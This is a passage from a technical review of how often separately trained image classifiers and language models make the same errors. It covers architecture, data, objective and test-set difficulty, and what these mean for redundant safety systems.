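Meding and colleagues included a vision transformer in a second set of eleven networks, which they chose to be as different as possible. At least ten of the eleven were wrong on 11.5% of the ImageNet images, or about 5,750. If the networks had the same average accuracy but made independent errors, this would happen on about three images. But these networks also differed in training objective and data, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the transformer.

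*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, testing six networks on roughly 1,600 brain scans. On 29 scans, one of two convolutional networks, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, was right and the other was wrong. ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-L/16 differed in this way on only 22. The gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the transformer's errors were more distinctive.

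All these networks classified about 95% of the scans correctly. ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny and ViT-L/16 must therefore have shared about 60 errors, and their κ was above 0.8. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only three or four. No ensemble with fitted weights was significantly more accurate than the best single network.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) compared an even wider range of methods on a single hyperspectral image of farmland, which records 204 wavelength bands for each pixel. Ten classifiers assigned each pixel to one of 16 types of land cover. They included convolutional networks, a transformer, a state-space model (a newer kind of network that processes its input as a sequence) and three older methods that are not neural networks. Each classifier got the same amount of tuning, so that the effects of poor tuning could not be mistaken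 for differences between methods.

Faghih and colleagues trained ten classifiers with five seeds each. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels with every seed. We would expect ten independent classifiers to share only about 38 errors with a single seed, even if each were wrong half the time. However, the 1,156 pixels are not separate pieces of evidence, because neighbouring pixels in a field are nearly identical. The shared errors are also largely the same mistake. With one of the seeds, confusing one particular type of land cover with another accounted for 83% of the wrong answers on the pixels that all ten classifiers misclassified.

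The strongest sign that the kind of model affects its errors comes from vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 of them from eight families. The average error correlation was 0.67 for two models from the same family and 0.53 for two from different families, a statistically significant difference. But models in a family usually share training data and methods as well as an architecture, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to architecture.

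A correlation of 0.53 is still high. One component accounts for 58% of the variance in the 17 models' errors, and dividing 17 by the largest eigenvalue gives an effective number of independent models of about 1.7. *Hidden Clones* gives 2.86, using a formula that also includes the smaller components.

Averaging over seeds also seems to bring only small gains in recent tests. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) tested networks on pneumonia in children's chest X-rays and reported average precision, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones (1 is perfect). Averaging three seeds raised average precision from 0.983 to 0.987 for a vision transformer and from 0.931 to 0.945 for a ResNet-18, one of the weakest networks in the test, but did not raise it for a VGG-16.

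### The networks or the test set?

A constant κ doesn't prove that all these networks work the same way. Suppose some images are so easy that every network gets them right, and others so hard that every network gets them wrong. Any two networks would then have a high κ, even if they made independent errors on the other images.

This could explain much of the controlled experiment's result. Thirteen networks with different settings and architectures were all correct on 48.2% of the images and all wrong on 14.3%. If their errors on the other 37.5% were independent, κ would still be about 0.57.

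Meding and colleagues tested this explanation by recalculating κ without the images that all the networks got right or all got wrong. κ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They concluded that the networks differ and that the mix of images in the test set hides their differences. In their view, removing those images did not guarantee a lower κ, because two networks could still have agreed on the remaining images.

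That is only partly convincing. Removing the images on which all the networks agree raises the share of disagreements among the rest, so κ has to fall. With the average figures from the controlled experiment, a κ of 0.7 on all images becomes about 0.3 on the remaining ones. Only a much larger fall would be evidence that the networks are unusually different. A stricter test would use one set of networks to select the images and another to calculate κ.

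This distinction doesn't help a redundant system while it is running, since the system can't skip the hard images. But it matters to anyone who wants to apply the published numbers elsewhere. If the test set largely determines κ, the value of 0.7 applies only to ImageNet and to networks of that accuracy, and κ could be higher or lower for road scenes. The values range from about 0.6 for the CIFAR-10 architecture search to more than 0.8 for the brain scans, so developers have to measure the overlap on their own task.

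## Do different training data and objectives change the errors more?

Most of the networks compared so far learned to predict labels from the same set of images. A developer who wants a more independent second channel can also change the images, the objective or both. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested this in 2021 and concluded that networks make "increasingly uncorrelated errors" as their training methods diverge. In their data the correlation did drop, but even the most different pair made errors that were far from independent. Changing only the data or only the objective has usually had smaller effects.

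### Five steps away from one network

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained or collected 82 ImageNet classifiers and compared each with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that was for years the standard choice for ImageNet. They grouped the other networks by how they differed from the ResNet-50, in what they considered increasing order of difference: seed, training settings, architecture, objective and data.

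The main analysis used only the roughly 50 networks with an accuracy between 74% and 78%. The average error inconsistency with the base network rose from 8.5% for a new seed to about 9.5% for different settings, 11.7% for a different architecture, 12.6% for a different objective and 18.4% for different training data.

The table shows some of these results as correlations, assuming the base network's accuracy is 76.5%. The last column gives the share of the base network's misclassified examples that the other network also misclassifies.

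| What changed | Other network | Accuracy | Error inconsistency | ρ | Wrong when the base is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 8.5% | 0.76 | 83% |
| Settings | ResNet-50 with softened labels | 74.3% | 11.3% | 0.70 | 81% |
| Architecture | MobileNet-V2 | 77.3% | 10.3% | 0.71 | 76% |
| Architecture | Inception-V3 | 77.4% | 12.7% | 0.64 | 71% |
| Architecture | ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 14.7% | 0.60 | 73% |
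| Objective | SimCLR | 75.6% | 12.8% | 0.65 | 75% |
| Objective | DeiT-Tiny | 74.5% | 12.5% | 0.66 | 78% |
| Data | ViT-S/16 | 77.9% | 12.5% | 0.65 | 71% |
| Data and objective | CLIP-S | 75.7% | 16.9% | 0.54 | 66% |
| Data and objective | CLIP-L, zero-shot | 76.6% | 21.4% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Data and objective | ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.37 | 53% |
| *For comparison* | *Independent network* | *75.5%* | *36.5%* | *0* | *24.5%* |

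SimCLR is trained first without labels, to match two altered versions of the same picture, and then on the ImageNet labels. DeiT-Tiny is a small vision transformer trained partly to match another network's outputs. ViT-S/16 was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of about 14 million pictures. CLIP, from OpenAI, and ALIGN, from Google, were trained to match pictures from the web to their captions. "Zero-shot" means that they used no ImageNet labels and picked the class name that best fitted each picture. CLIP-S has an extra final layer fitted to the ImageNet labels.

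The correlation with the base network's errors falls from 0.76 for a retrained ResNet-50 to 0.37 for ALIGN. ALIGN correctly classifies 47% of the images that the base network gets wrong, compared with 17% for the retrained copy. An independent network as accurate as ALIGN would correctly classify about 75% of them. ALIGN and the base network are both wrong on 12.5% of all the images, more than twice the 5.8% expected if their errors were independent.

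The errors of these networks are clearly correlated. If channels that rarely fail also had a correlation of 0.37, their joint failure rate would exceed the product of their individual failure rates by a much larger factor than it does for these networks. ImageNet results can't show what the correlation would be at such low error rates.

The table also supplies evidence missing from the controlled experiment by Meding and colleagues, who found that switching to DenseNet-121 changed the errors no more than a new seed did. Of the 17 architectures in the table, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 had the most distinctive errors. Even DenseNet-121 had a slightly lower correlation with the base network (0.70) than the retrained ResNet-50. The difference may come from the training settings, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not hold fixed when they changed the architecture.

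### What the different networks are good at

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues adjusted each network's confidence to match its accuracy before combining two networks. Combining the base network with ALIGN raised accuracy to 83.4%, almost 7 percentage points above the base network alone. Combining the base network with a retrained ResNet-50 gave only 77.3%.

Part of the gain comes from the larger number of images that only one network gets right. The combination was also correct on a larger share of these images, about 80% with ALIGN compared with about 60% with the retrained copy. To see why, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the networks' confidence on these images. Two ResNet-50s were about equally confident whichever of them was right. With CLIP-S, the network that was right tended to be more confident, so the combination usually gave the correct answer.

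CLIP-S did better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects. Networks that differed only in architecture also had their own strengths, but these were not concentrated in particular groups of classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that the split between man-made and natural subjects arises because CLIP's training pictures were collected separately. CLIP-S and SimCLR show the same split, which supports this explanation because both networks learned by matching related inputs rather than by predicting labels.

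Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried using this split directly by giving each network more weight in the area where it is stronger. With ResNet-50 and CLIP-S, accuracy rose from 80.42% to 80.45%, a gain of fewer than 15 images. The networks' confidence already contained nearly all the useful information.

Even a much weaker network can be a useful backup if its training was different enough. The zero-shot version of CLIP-S is right on only 63% of all images, but on 29% of those that the base network gets wrong. The retrained ResNet-50, which is 13 percentage points more accurate than CLIP-S, is right on only 17% of those same images. This qualifies Mania and Sra's finding that weak networks can correct few of a strong network's errors. ALIGN is right and the slightly more accurate ResNet-50 is wrong on 11% of all images, a larger share than for any pair in Mania and Sra's study.

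### Data, objective or labels?

The experiment cannot show how much each step contributes because, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge, the steps are nested. A network with a new objective may also have a new architecture and new settings, and a network with new data may differ in all of these. There are also few networks to compare, since only two in the accuracy range represent a change of objective and four represent a change of data.

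Among these few networks, a change in objective or data does not always alter the errors more than a change in architecture. SimCLR, which has a different objective, has errors about as correlated with the base network's as those of Inception-V3, which has a different architecture. ViT-B/16's errors are less correlated with the base network's than either, although it also learned to predict labels from the same images. ViT-S/16 learned from a larger dataset than the base network did, but its correlation of 0.65 is well within the range of the ImageNet-trained architectures. Only CLIP and ALIGN show large drops in correlation, and both combine web images with a caption-matching objective.

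The zero-shot networks were not trained on ImageNet's distinctions between similar classes, so they make some errors that a network trained on the labels would avoid. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested versions with a final layer fitted to the labels, which makes it possible to estimate this effect.

| Network | ρ with the base, zero-shot | ρ with the base, fitted to labels | Both wrong, zero-shot | Both wrong, fitted to labels |
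|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S | 0.40 | 0.54 | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| CLIP-L | 0.40 | 0.50 | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| ALIGN | 0.37 | 0.48 | 12.5% | 11.0% |

Fitting the final layer raises the correlation in all three cases but makes joint failures rarer. A zero-shot network's extra errors lower ρ because the base network doesn't share most of them, but they don't reduce the number of joint failures. A developer who chose the pair with the lowest correlation would therefore pick the less reliable system.

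The study's best evidence for an effect of data alone comes from BiT-1k, a network outside the accuracy range. Like the base network, BiT-1k was trained to predict labels, but it was trained on JFT, a very large Google dataset, before ImageNet. Its correlation with the base network is 0.52, compared with 0.66 for EfficientNet-B3, which was trained only on ImageNet. BiT-1k is slightly more accurate than EfficientNet-B3 (82.9% against 80.9%), so its highest possible correlation with the base network is lower (0.82 against 0.88), but this difference is too small to explain the gap. Separately collected data thus seem to reduce the correlation even without a new objective, although one pair of networks is weak evidence.

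All these comparisons also involve the same ResNet-50, so they don't show whether two networks trained on huge collections would differ as much from each other. Adding zero-shot ALIGN raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B3 by 4 percentage points but that of BiT-1k by only 0.3. The smaller gain doesn't prove that BiT-1k shares more errors with ALIGN, because BiT-1k had fewer errors left to correct. But ALIGN's large benefit to a ResNet-50 doesn't carry over to every network, which matters because many developers now start from networks already trained on web-scale data.

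### Splitting one dataset between two networks

Gottschalk and colleagues separated the effects more cleanly by varying three things independently. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks with the same or different training data, architectures and initialisers (the rules for drawing the starting weights), and ran each of the eight combinations ten times. For different data, they split one dataset into two halves with no pictures in common. For a different architecture, they added a third convolutional layer to a network with two.

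The experiments used handwritten letters from EMNIST and small images from CIFAR-10. The table shows four of the eight combinations. The joint failure rates can be calculated from the correlation and the average accuracy.

| Pair of networks | EMNIST: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong | CIFAR-10: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
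| Same data, different architecture and initialiser | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
| Different data, same architecture and initialiser | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
| Everything different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Only changing the training data noticeably affected the correlation between the networks' errors. Adding a layer or using a different initialiser had almost no effect, whether or not the two networks shared their data. In all eight combinations, a chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis that the errors were independent.

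Training the networks on separate data did not lower their joint failure rate. On EMNIST, a smaller share of their errors coincided, but each network made more errors, and the two effects cancelled out. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy was larger than the benefit, so a system that fails only when both networks fail would have failed more often. A developer with a fixed stock of labelled pictures would therefore have gained nothing by dividing it between two networks.

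It is not clear why the accuracy fell. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half of the data to make the comparison fair. Networks trained on separate halves should then be as accurate as networks that share a half, but they were about 6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10. If the networks with separate halves learned from fewer images, their lower correlation might be partly due to having less training data rather than different data.

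Splitting the training data has changed errors less on larger or harder datasets. When Meding and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet, κ was still about 0.7, as it was with a new seed. Random halves of a dataset can contain different pictures of trucks, but the pictures are of the same kinds, come from the same sources and share any bias in how people photographed or labelled them. Results from split datasets are therefore weak evidence about datasets that separate teams collected in different places.

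### Random samples with repeats

Bootstrapping is an older way to vary the data. Each network gets a training set as large as the original, drawn from it at random with repeats. A given picture has a chance of 1 − 1/N of being missed in one draw from N pictures, so the chance that all N draws miss it is

(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

Each network therefore sees only about 63% of the distinct pictures, and about 63% of those also appear in another network's sample.

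Bootstrapping works well for decision trees, but neural networks already vary from run to run because of their random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) warned that bootstrapping can hurt their performance, since each network misses more than a third of the distinct examples. It recommended training every network on the full dataset instead.

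Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether the missing examples explain the poor results. Even after they adjusted for the number of distinct examples, bootstrapped ensembles were no better than simpler ones. Drawing different samples apparently adds little useful variety beyond what a new seed provides. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) similarly found that bootstrapping made both the individual networks and the ensembles worse in every experiment.

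These studies measure the performance of the whole ensemble and do not separately measure how much its members' errors overlap. Bootstrapping might well reduce the correlation a little, as splitting the data did in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, but still produce a worse ensemble because its members are weaker.

### One architecture on two datasets

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared a much stronger change of data with changes of architecture. It used one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of various paintings. Repainting destroys the original textures but keeps the shapes, so the second network had to rely more on shape.

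They predicted that these two networks would share fewer errors than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, another convolutional network, both trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The table gives κ for both pairs and for two others they tested. BagNet-9 is deliberately restricted to judging an image from tiny patches, without regard to how they fit together.

| Test images | ResNet-50 and VGG-16 | ResNet-50 and vision transformer | ResNet-50 and BagNet-9 | ResNet-50 on two datasets |
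|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Repainted pictures | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Shape of one object, texture of another | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The prediction held on all five sets of images, although the difference on silhouettes is too small to mean much, because with only 160 images each κ could easily be off by 0.1. On the other four sets, new data also had a larger effect than switching to a vision transformer.

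Architecture sometimes matters too. On sketches and silhouettes, BagNet-9's errors had even less in common with the ResNet-50's than those of the network trained on repainted pictures did, and its average κ over the five sets was slightly lower. VGG-16 and the vision transformer can learn much the same patterns as a ResNet-50, whereas BagNet-9 cannot detect overall shape at all. An architecture may change the errors this much only if it prevents the network from using some of the patterns that other networks use.

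Differences in accuracy probably exaggerate some of these contrasts. The network trained on repainted pictures presumably made far fewer errors on the repainted test set, and a restricted network such as BagNet-9 presumably made more errors than the ResNet-50. As with the zero-shot networks, a low κ may reflect a gap in accuracy as well as errors on different images. All five test sets also contain unusual images, and the networks might agree more on ordinary photographs.

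Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar pattern when they compared different kinds of algorithm on the same sample of CIFAR-10. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of logistic regression, decision-tree methods and simpler neural networks. However, Li and colleagues used only 2,000 training pictures and did not try to make the algorithms accurate. When Faghih and colleagues tuned ten methods equally on the farmland image, the four strongest came from different families, yet pairs of them shared more errors on average than pairs drawn from all ten (an overlap of 0.54 compared with 0.47). Using a very different algorithm may therefore help less when both algorithms have to be good at the task.

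### Changing only the objective

SimCLR had a modest effect in the five-step experiment, and Geirhos and colleagues found something similar. They tested eight networks that had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, apart from a final layer that was added afterward and trained on the labels. On sketches, these networks made largely the same errors as networks trained on labels from the start.

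The SimCLR networks were unusually good at recognising some distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues traced this to the way SimCLR crops, recolours and blurs its training images. Networks trained to predict labels from images altered in the same way were just as good. An effect that seems to come from a new objective can therefore come from a change in the training data.

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful comparison between CLIP and DINO, a method that uses no captions or labels. The original CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and the original DINO from 1.3 million, so the differences between them could have come from the objective or the data. Liu and colleagues trained both from scratch on the same 10 million pictures, with the same architecture and settings.

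The two networks were almost equally accurate when fitted to the ImageNet labels (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). On a test of distinguishing car models, CLIP reached 74.7% and DINO only 54.1%. The gap was nearly as wide between the original versions, so captions seem to explain it better than dataset size does. CLIP was also better at tasks that involve reading text in images. When Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of pictures that only one network treated as similar, CLIP grouped pictures by the type of object or the text in them, and DINO grouped them by colour and style.

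Changing the objective alone can therefore give a network very different strengths. However, Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the two networks fail on the same pictures. The gap in accuracy on car models means that exactly one of them is right on at least a fifth of those pictures, but DINO might never be right where CLIP is wrong. CLIP also learned from captions, which contain information that the pictures don't, so the two networks' training data were not entirely the same.

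Other recent studies compare the networks' internal representations, the numbers a network computes from an image before it chooses an answer. *MOSAIC* (2026), which examined networks for microscope images of tissue, found that a shared objective predicts similar representations more reliably than a shared architecture does. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how closely the representations of seven CLIP networks, which differed only in their training data, resemble those of other vision models. The choice of dataset made little difference, although a network trained only on faces stood out in a separate test. No single factor explained the degree of resemblance.

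Inferring shared errors from either result would be risky. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a standard measure of similarity between representations was not well correlated with the overlap in errors, so two networks can represent images differently and still fail on the same ones.

### Language models and mixed families

Recent language models and vision-language models from different companies usually differ in several ways at once, so they offer a looser test. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of the same language model to judge other models' answers, changing only the seed. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average for different models in the same comparison was 0.24. Adding the second copy raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

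This matches the order Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found, but the average of 0.24 is well below the 0.56 for the three leading models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found no consistent benefit from choosing models from different families.

The benefit looks steadier among the vision-language models in *Hidden Clones*, where the correlation was 0.13 to 0.15 higher within families than between them on all three sets of questions. But three of the 15 pairs from the same family consist of differently fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model, and another is a single Molmo model with two different prompts. These near-copies raise the average correlation within families, so the gap probably overstates what a developer gains by switching from one company's model to another's.

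*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using models from different families did not reduce shared errors in fact-checking. A Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba shared more errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Using a Gemma model to audit the Qwen models' conclusions did not reduce the overlap either.

The measured overlap between each fact-checking system and the judge it replaced did matter. The system with the lowest error consistency (0.34) brought the largest improvement, 10 percentage points, while the one with the highest (0.65) brought the smallest, 3 points. This is suggestive at best, since there were only six systems and two judges. The most useful combination paired a large and a small model from the same family.

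## Why do separately trained networks fail on the same inputs?

Networks with no connection between them can make correlated errors simply because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved this for separately written programs, and the proof also applies to neural networks.

### Varying difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of all the programs that programmers might write for a task. For neural networks, the population can be every network that a given training procedure might produce from different seeds. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a network drawn at random from this population gets x wrong. The average difficulty over all inputs is the error rate p of a typical network.

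Now draw two networks independently. On a particular input x, each is wrong with probability θ(x), so both are wrong with probability θ(x)². The overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

P(both wrong) = p² + Var(θ)

The term p² is what the product rule predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, the networks fail together more often than the product rule predicts, and the correlation between their errors is

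ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of the tosses instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. Neither coin influences the other, but if one lands tails, the condition is probably the one that favours tails. Similarly, if one network fails, the input is probably hard, so the other network is more likely to fail too.

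Networks that differ only in seed are independent draws by construction, so variation in difficulty accounts for their entire average correlation, whatever the task. This does not explain why particular inputs are difficult. Difficulty depends on the population of networks as well as on the input, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that a different development process would change it. For example, if the training pictures include no overturned trucks, an overturned truck may be difficult for every network trained on them, however clear the image.

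The formula also gives the average over many possible pairs of networks, and the particular pair in a car may differ from that average. Two networks from the same population might, by chance, share no errors.

### A worked example

Suppose all the networks get the same 46% of the images right and the same 11.5% wrong. On each of the remaining images, a network is wrong with probability 0.4, independently of the other networks. For 10,000 images, we would expect the following numbers.

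| Images | Number | Difficulty | Errors per network | Joint failures of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never missed | 4,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always missed | 1,150 | 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Sometimes missed | 4,250 | 0.4 | 1,700 | 680 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.285 (average) | 2,850 | 1,830 |

The product rule predicts only 0.285² × 10,000 = 812 joint failures. The variance of difficulty across inputs is 0.183 − 0.081 = 0.102, so the correlation between the networks' failures is ρ = 0.102 / (0.285 × 0.715) = 0.50, even though the networks are not linked.

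The correlation is higher if the images in the middle group also differ in difficulty. If half of them have a difficulty of 0.1 and the other half 0.7, the error rate stays the same but ρ rises to 0.69, close to the κ of 0.7 in the controlled ResNet-18 experiment.

Difficulty also limits what a majority vote can do. On any input that more than half of the population gets wrong, adding networks makes a wrong majority more likely. In the example with a constant difficulty of 0.4, a vote of very many networks would get the whole middle group right but still fail on the 11.5% that everyone misses. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote needs 17 such programs to get below one failure in a billion, whereas five would be enough if their failures were independent.

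### Two training methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that come from different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. On a given input, one network from each method fails with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

P(both wrong) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

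Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two networks then fail together less often than independent networks would.

For example, suppose that half of all images show daytime scenes and half night scenes. Networks from method A never fail on daytime images and fail on 10% of night images. The table pairs method A with four possible versions of method B, each with an average error rate of 5%, so the product rule always predicts that both networks fail on 0.25% of images.

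| B's error rate by day | B's error rate at night | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.50% |
| 2% | 8% | 0.40% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies this model to image classifiers, overgeneralizes in stating that failures will be negatively correlated if the methods have different difficulty functions. A method with error rates of 2% and 8% has a different difficulty function from A, but both fail more often on the night scenes, so their failures have positive covariance.

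Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They add that mixing methods should beat using a single method even if the covariance is positive. But a mixed pair is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the average of the two single-method pairs. With the 2% and 8% version of B, two A networks fail together on 0.50% of the images, a mixed pair on 0.40% and two B networks on 0.34%. Majority votes don't have even that guarantee, and Littlewood and colleagues note that three programs from three methods can do worse than three from one.

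Negative correlation occurs in practice. Bishop describes an experiment on reactor-protection programs in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults almost never caused failures together, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. Similarly, if one detector's only errors were reporting nonexistent objects and another's were missing real ones, they would never both be wrong about whether an object was present, but the car would still need a way to choose between them when they disagreed.

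### "Trivial" and "impossible" images

The proportions in the worked example come from Meding and colleagues, who compared eleven networks chosen to be different. These included a vision transformer, CLIP, SimCLR, a recurrent network (one that processes its own output again), a heavily compressed network and one trained to resist images designed to mislead it. They called an image "trivial" if at least ten of the eleven networks got it right and "impossible" if at least ten got it wrong. On ImageNet, 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. If the networks had made errors independently and all the images had been equally difficult, only about 10% would have been trivial.

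For the ResNet-18 variants, Meding and colleagues also simulated distributions in which most images are easy and progressively fewer are harder, but these did not reproduce the results either. Only a U-shaped distribution, with many very easy and many very hard images, would reproduce them. A similar split appeared within a single training run. The base network learned some images in its first pass through the data and never forgot them, and it never learned others. Its results on the rest kept changing. From one pass to the next, an average of 12% of the images switched between right and wrong.

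People can often tell which images are difficult for networks. Meding and colleagues showed nine people 149 pairs of images, each with one that all the networks had classified correctly and one that all had got wrong. When asked which image was easier for a network, the participants chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The least successful participant scored 72%. The test used only extreme cases, so people would probably do worse on a random pair of images.

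### Does removing these images show that the networks are independent?

After Meding and colleagues removed these images, κ was nearly zero for many pairs of networks. They took this as a sign that some of the networks make "truly independent decisions". But κ has to fall when it is calculated from the errors of the same networks that were used to select the images, and the size of this bias is easy to calculate for a simple case.

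Suppose that an image's difficulty is the probability that a network gets it wrong, that difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that eleven networks err independently on each image. The correlation between two of them is 0.33 on average. If we remove every image that at most one network gets wrong or at most one gets right, the correlation on the remaining images is 0.09. If we had applied the same rule to the errors of eleven other networks, it would have been 0.19. The correlation drops from 0.33 to 0.19 because the remaining images differ less in difficulty. The further drop to 0.09 is an artifact of using the same networks to select the images and to measure the correlation.

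Removing the trivial and impossible images also magnifies differences in accuracy between networks, and Klein and colleagues showed that such differences limit how high κ can go. For example, if two networks are right on 80% and 60% of all images, their κ on the full test set can be at most 0.55. If both get the trivial images right and the impossible ones wrong, their accuracies on the remaining images are 80% and 33%, and their κ on those images can be at most 0.22.

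A κ near zero on the remaining images is therefore weak evidence of independence. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), an audit of language model ensembles, avoids the circularity by using 15 models to determine question difficulty and analysing the errors of 15 others. The same design would work for image classifiers.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some images seem difficult only because the test set labels them incorrectly. If a picture of a truck is labelled "bus", every network that recognises the truck is marked wrong. Mislabelled images therefore inflate the measured overlap between the networks' errors.

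Wrong test labels can greatly inflate the measured rate of joint failures when real errors are rare. Suppose that two networks each miss 1 object in 1,000 independently, and that 1 in 10,000 test labels is wrong. The true rate of joint failures is one in a million, but the measured rate would be about 101 in a million, nearly all caused by the labels. Wrong labels in the training data are more serious, because several networks can learn the same real mistake from them.

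Around 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, according to a study that Meding and colleagues cite. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that the best networks of the time had an error rate of about 11% with the original labels and 9% with corrected ones. Human raters who looked at the supposed mistakes judged some to be correct and others impossible to decide. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an expert panel reviewed the remaining mistakes of highly accurate models and found that the models had often correctly named another object in the picture.

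Other labels are correct but overlap. *Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?* (2017) examined 400 failures of an ensemble of five networks. Some pictures of desks could equally well have been labelled "monitor", "desktop computer", "computer keyboard" or "notebook". Meding and colleagues' base network had some of its lowest accuracies on classes such as "screen" and "notebook computer", and some of its highest on distinctive animals such as the three-toed sloth.

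Meding and colleagues concluded that label errors amplify the split between trivial and impossible images but do not cause it. Their counts suggest that label errors could contribute substantially. An automated check flagged 5,440 suspicious labels, of which 2,643 belonged to images in the middle group. The other 2,800 or so belonged to trivial or impossible images, and probably mostly to impossible ones, since nearly all the networks agree with the label of a trivial image. In that case, close to half of the 5,750 impossible images would have suspicious labels. However, many suspicious labels turn out to be correct, so wrong labels are unlikely to account for most of the impossible images.

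Label disagreement does not explain the middle group. People who checked the suspicious labels disagreed about 9% of the images in this group, almost the same share as in the whole dataset.

### Missing information

Separately trained networks can fail on the same image because it does not contain the information they need. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van or by darkness, a second network that uses the same image has no more information than the first. Distance has a similar effect on a car's sensors, because a distant object produces fewer pixels or laser returns. New training data would help little in such cases, but a different sensor might.

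Meding and colleagues created a dataset in which they controlled this kind of difficulty. Each picture was random coloured noise, and the 100 classes differed only in how much the pixel values varied. The standard deviation was 1 in class 1, 2 in class 2 and so on, so classes 1 and 2 were easy to tell apart but classes 99 and 100 looked almost identical. The overlap between neighbouring classes predicted the networks' accuracy very well, and κ was again high. Networks can therefore share errors simply because some classes are hard to distinguish, even when the images contain no objects or textures.

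In a second experiment, Meding and colleagues had eight people describe 300 photographs and compared their answers with the networks' average accuracy.

| Description | Answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a main category? | Yes | 64% |
| | Maybe | 44% |
| | No | 37% |
| Is the presentation unusual? | No | 61% |
| | Slightly | 55% |
| | Very | 34% |

These results exclude images with known label errors. The number of different kinds of object in an image correlated with accuracy at −0.37, so it explains only about 14% of the variation. These features don't necessarily hide the object. People can usually recognise a chair from an odd angle, even if they can also tell that a network might not. In the 2017 study, only 43 of the 400 failures were images that people found especially hard.

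In the experiment by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, ALIGN correctly classified 47% of the images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Except for a few that ALIGN guessed by luck, those images must have had usable labels and enough information to classify them, so the ResNet-50 failed because of what it had learned.

### Patterns that many networks learn

Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same common patterns and miss the same rare ones. Jiang and colleagues found that a few patterns occurred in many CIFAR-10 images, while most were rare. The more images contained a pattern, the more of their 20 ResNet-18s had learned it.

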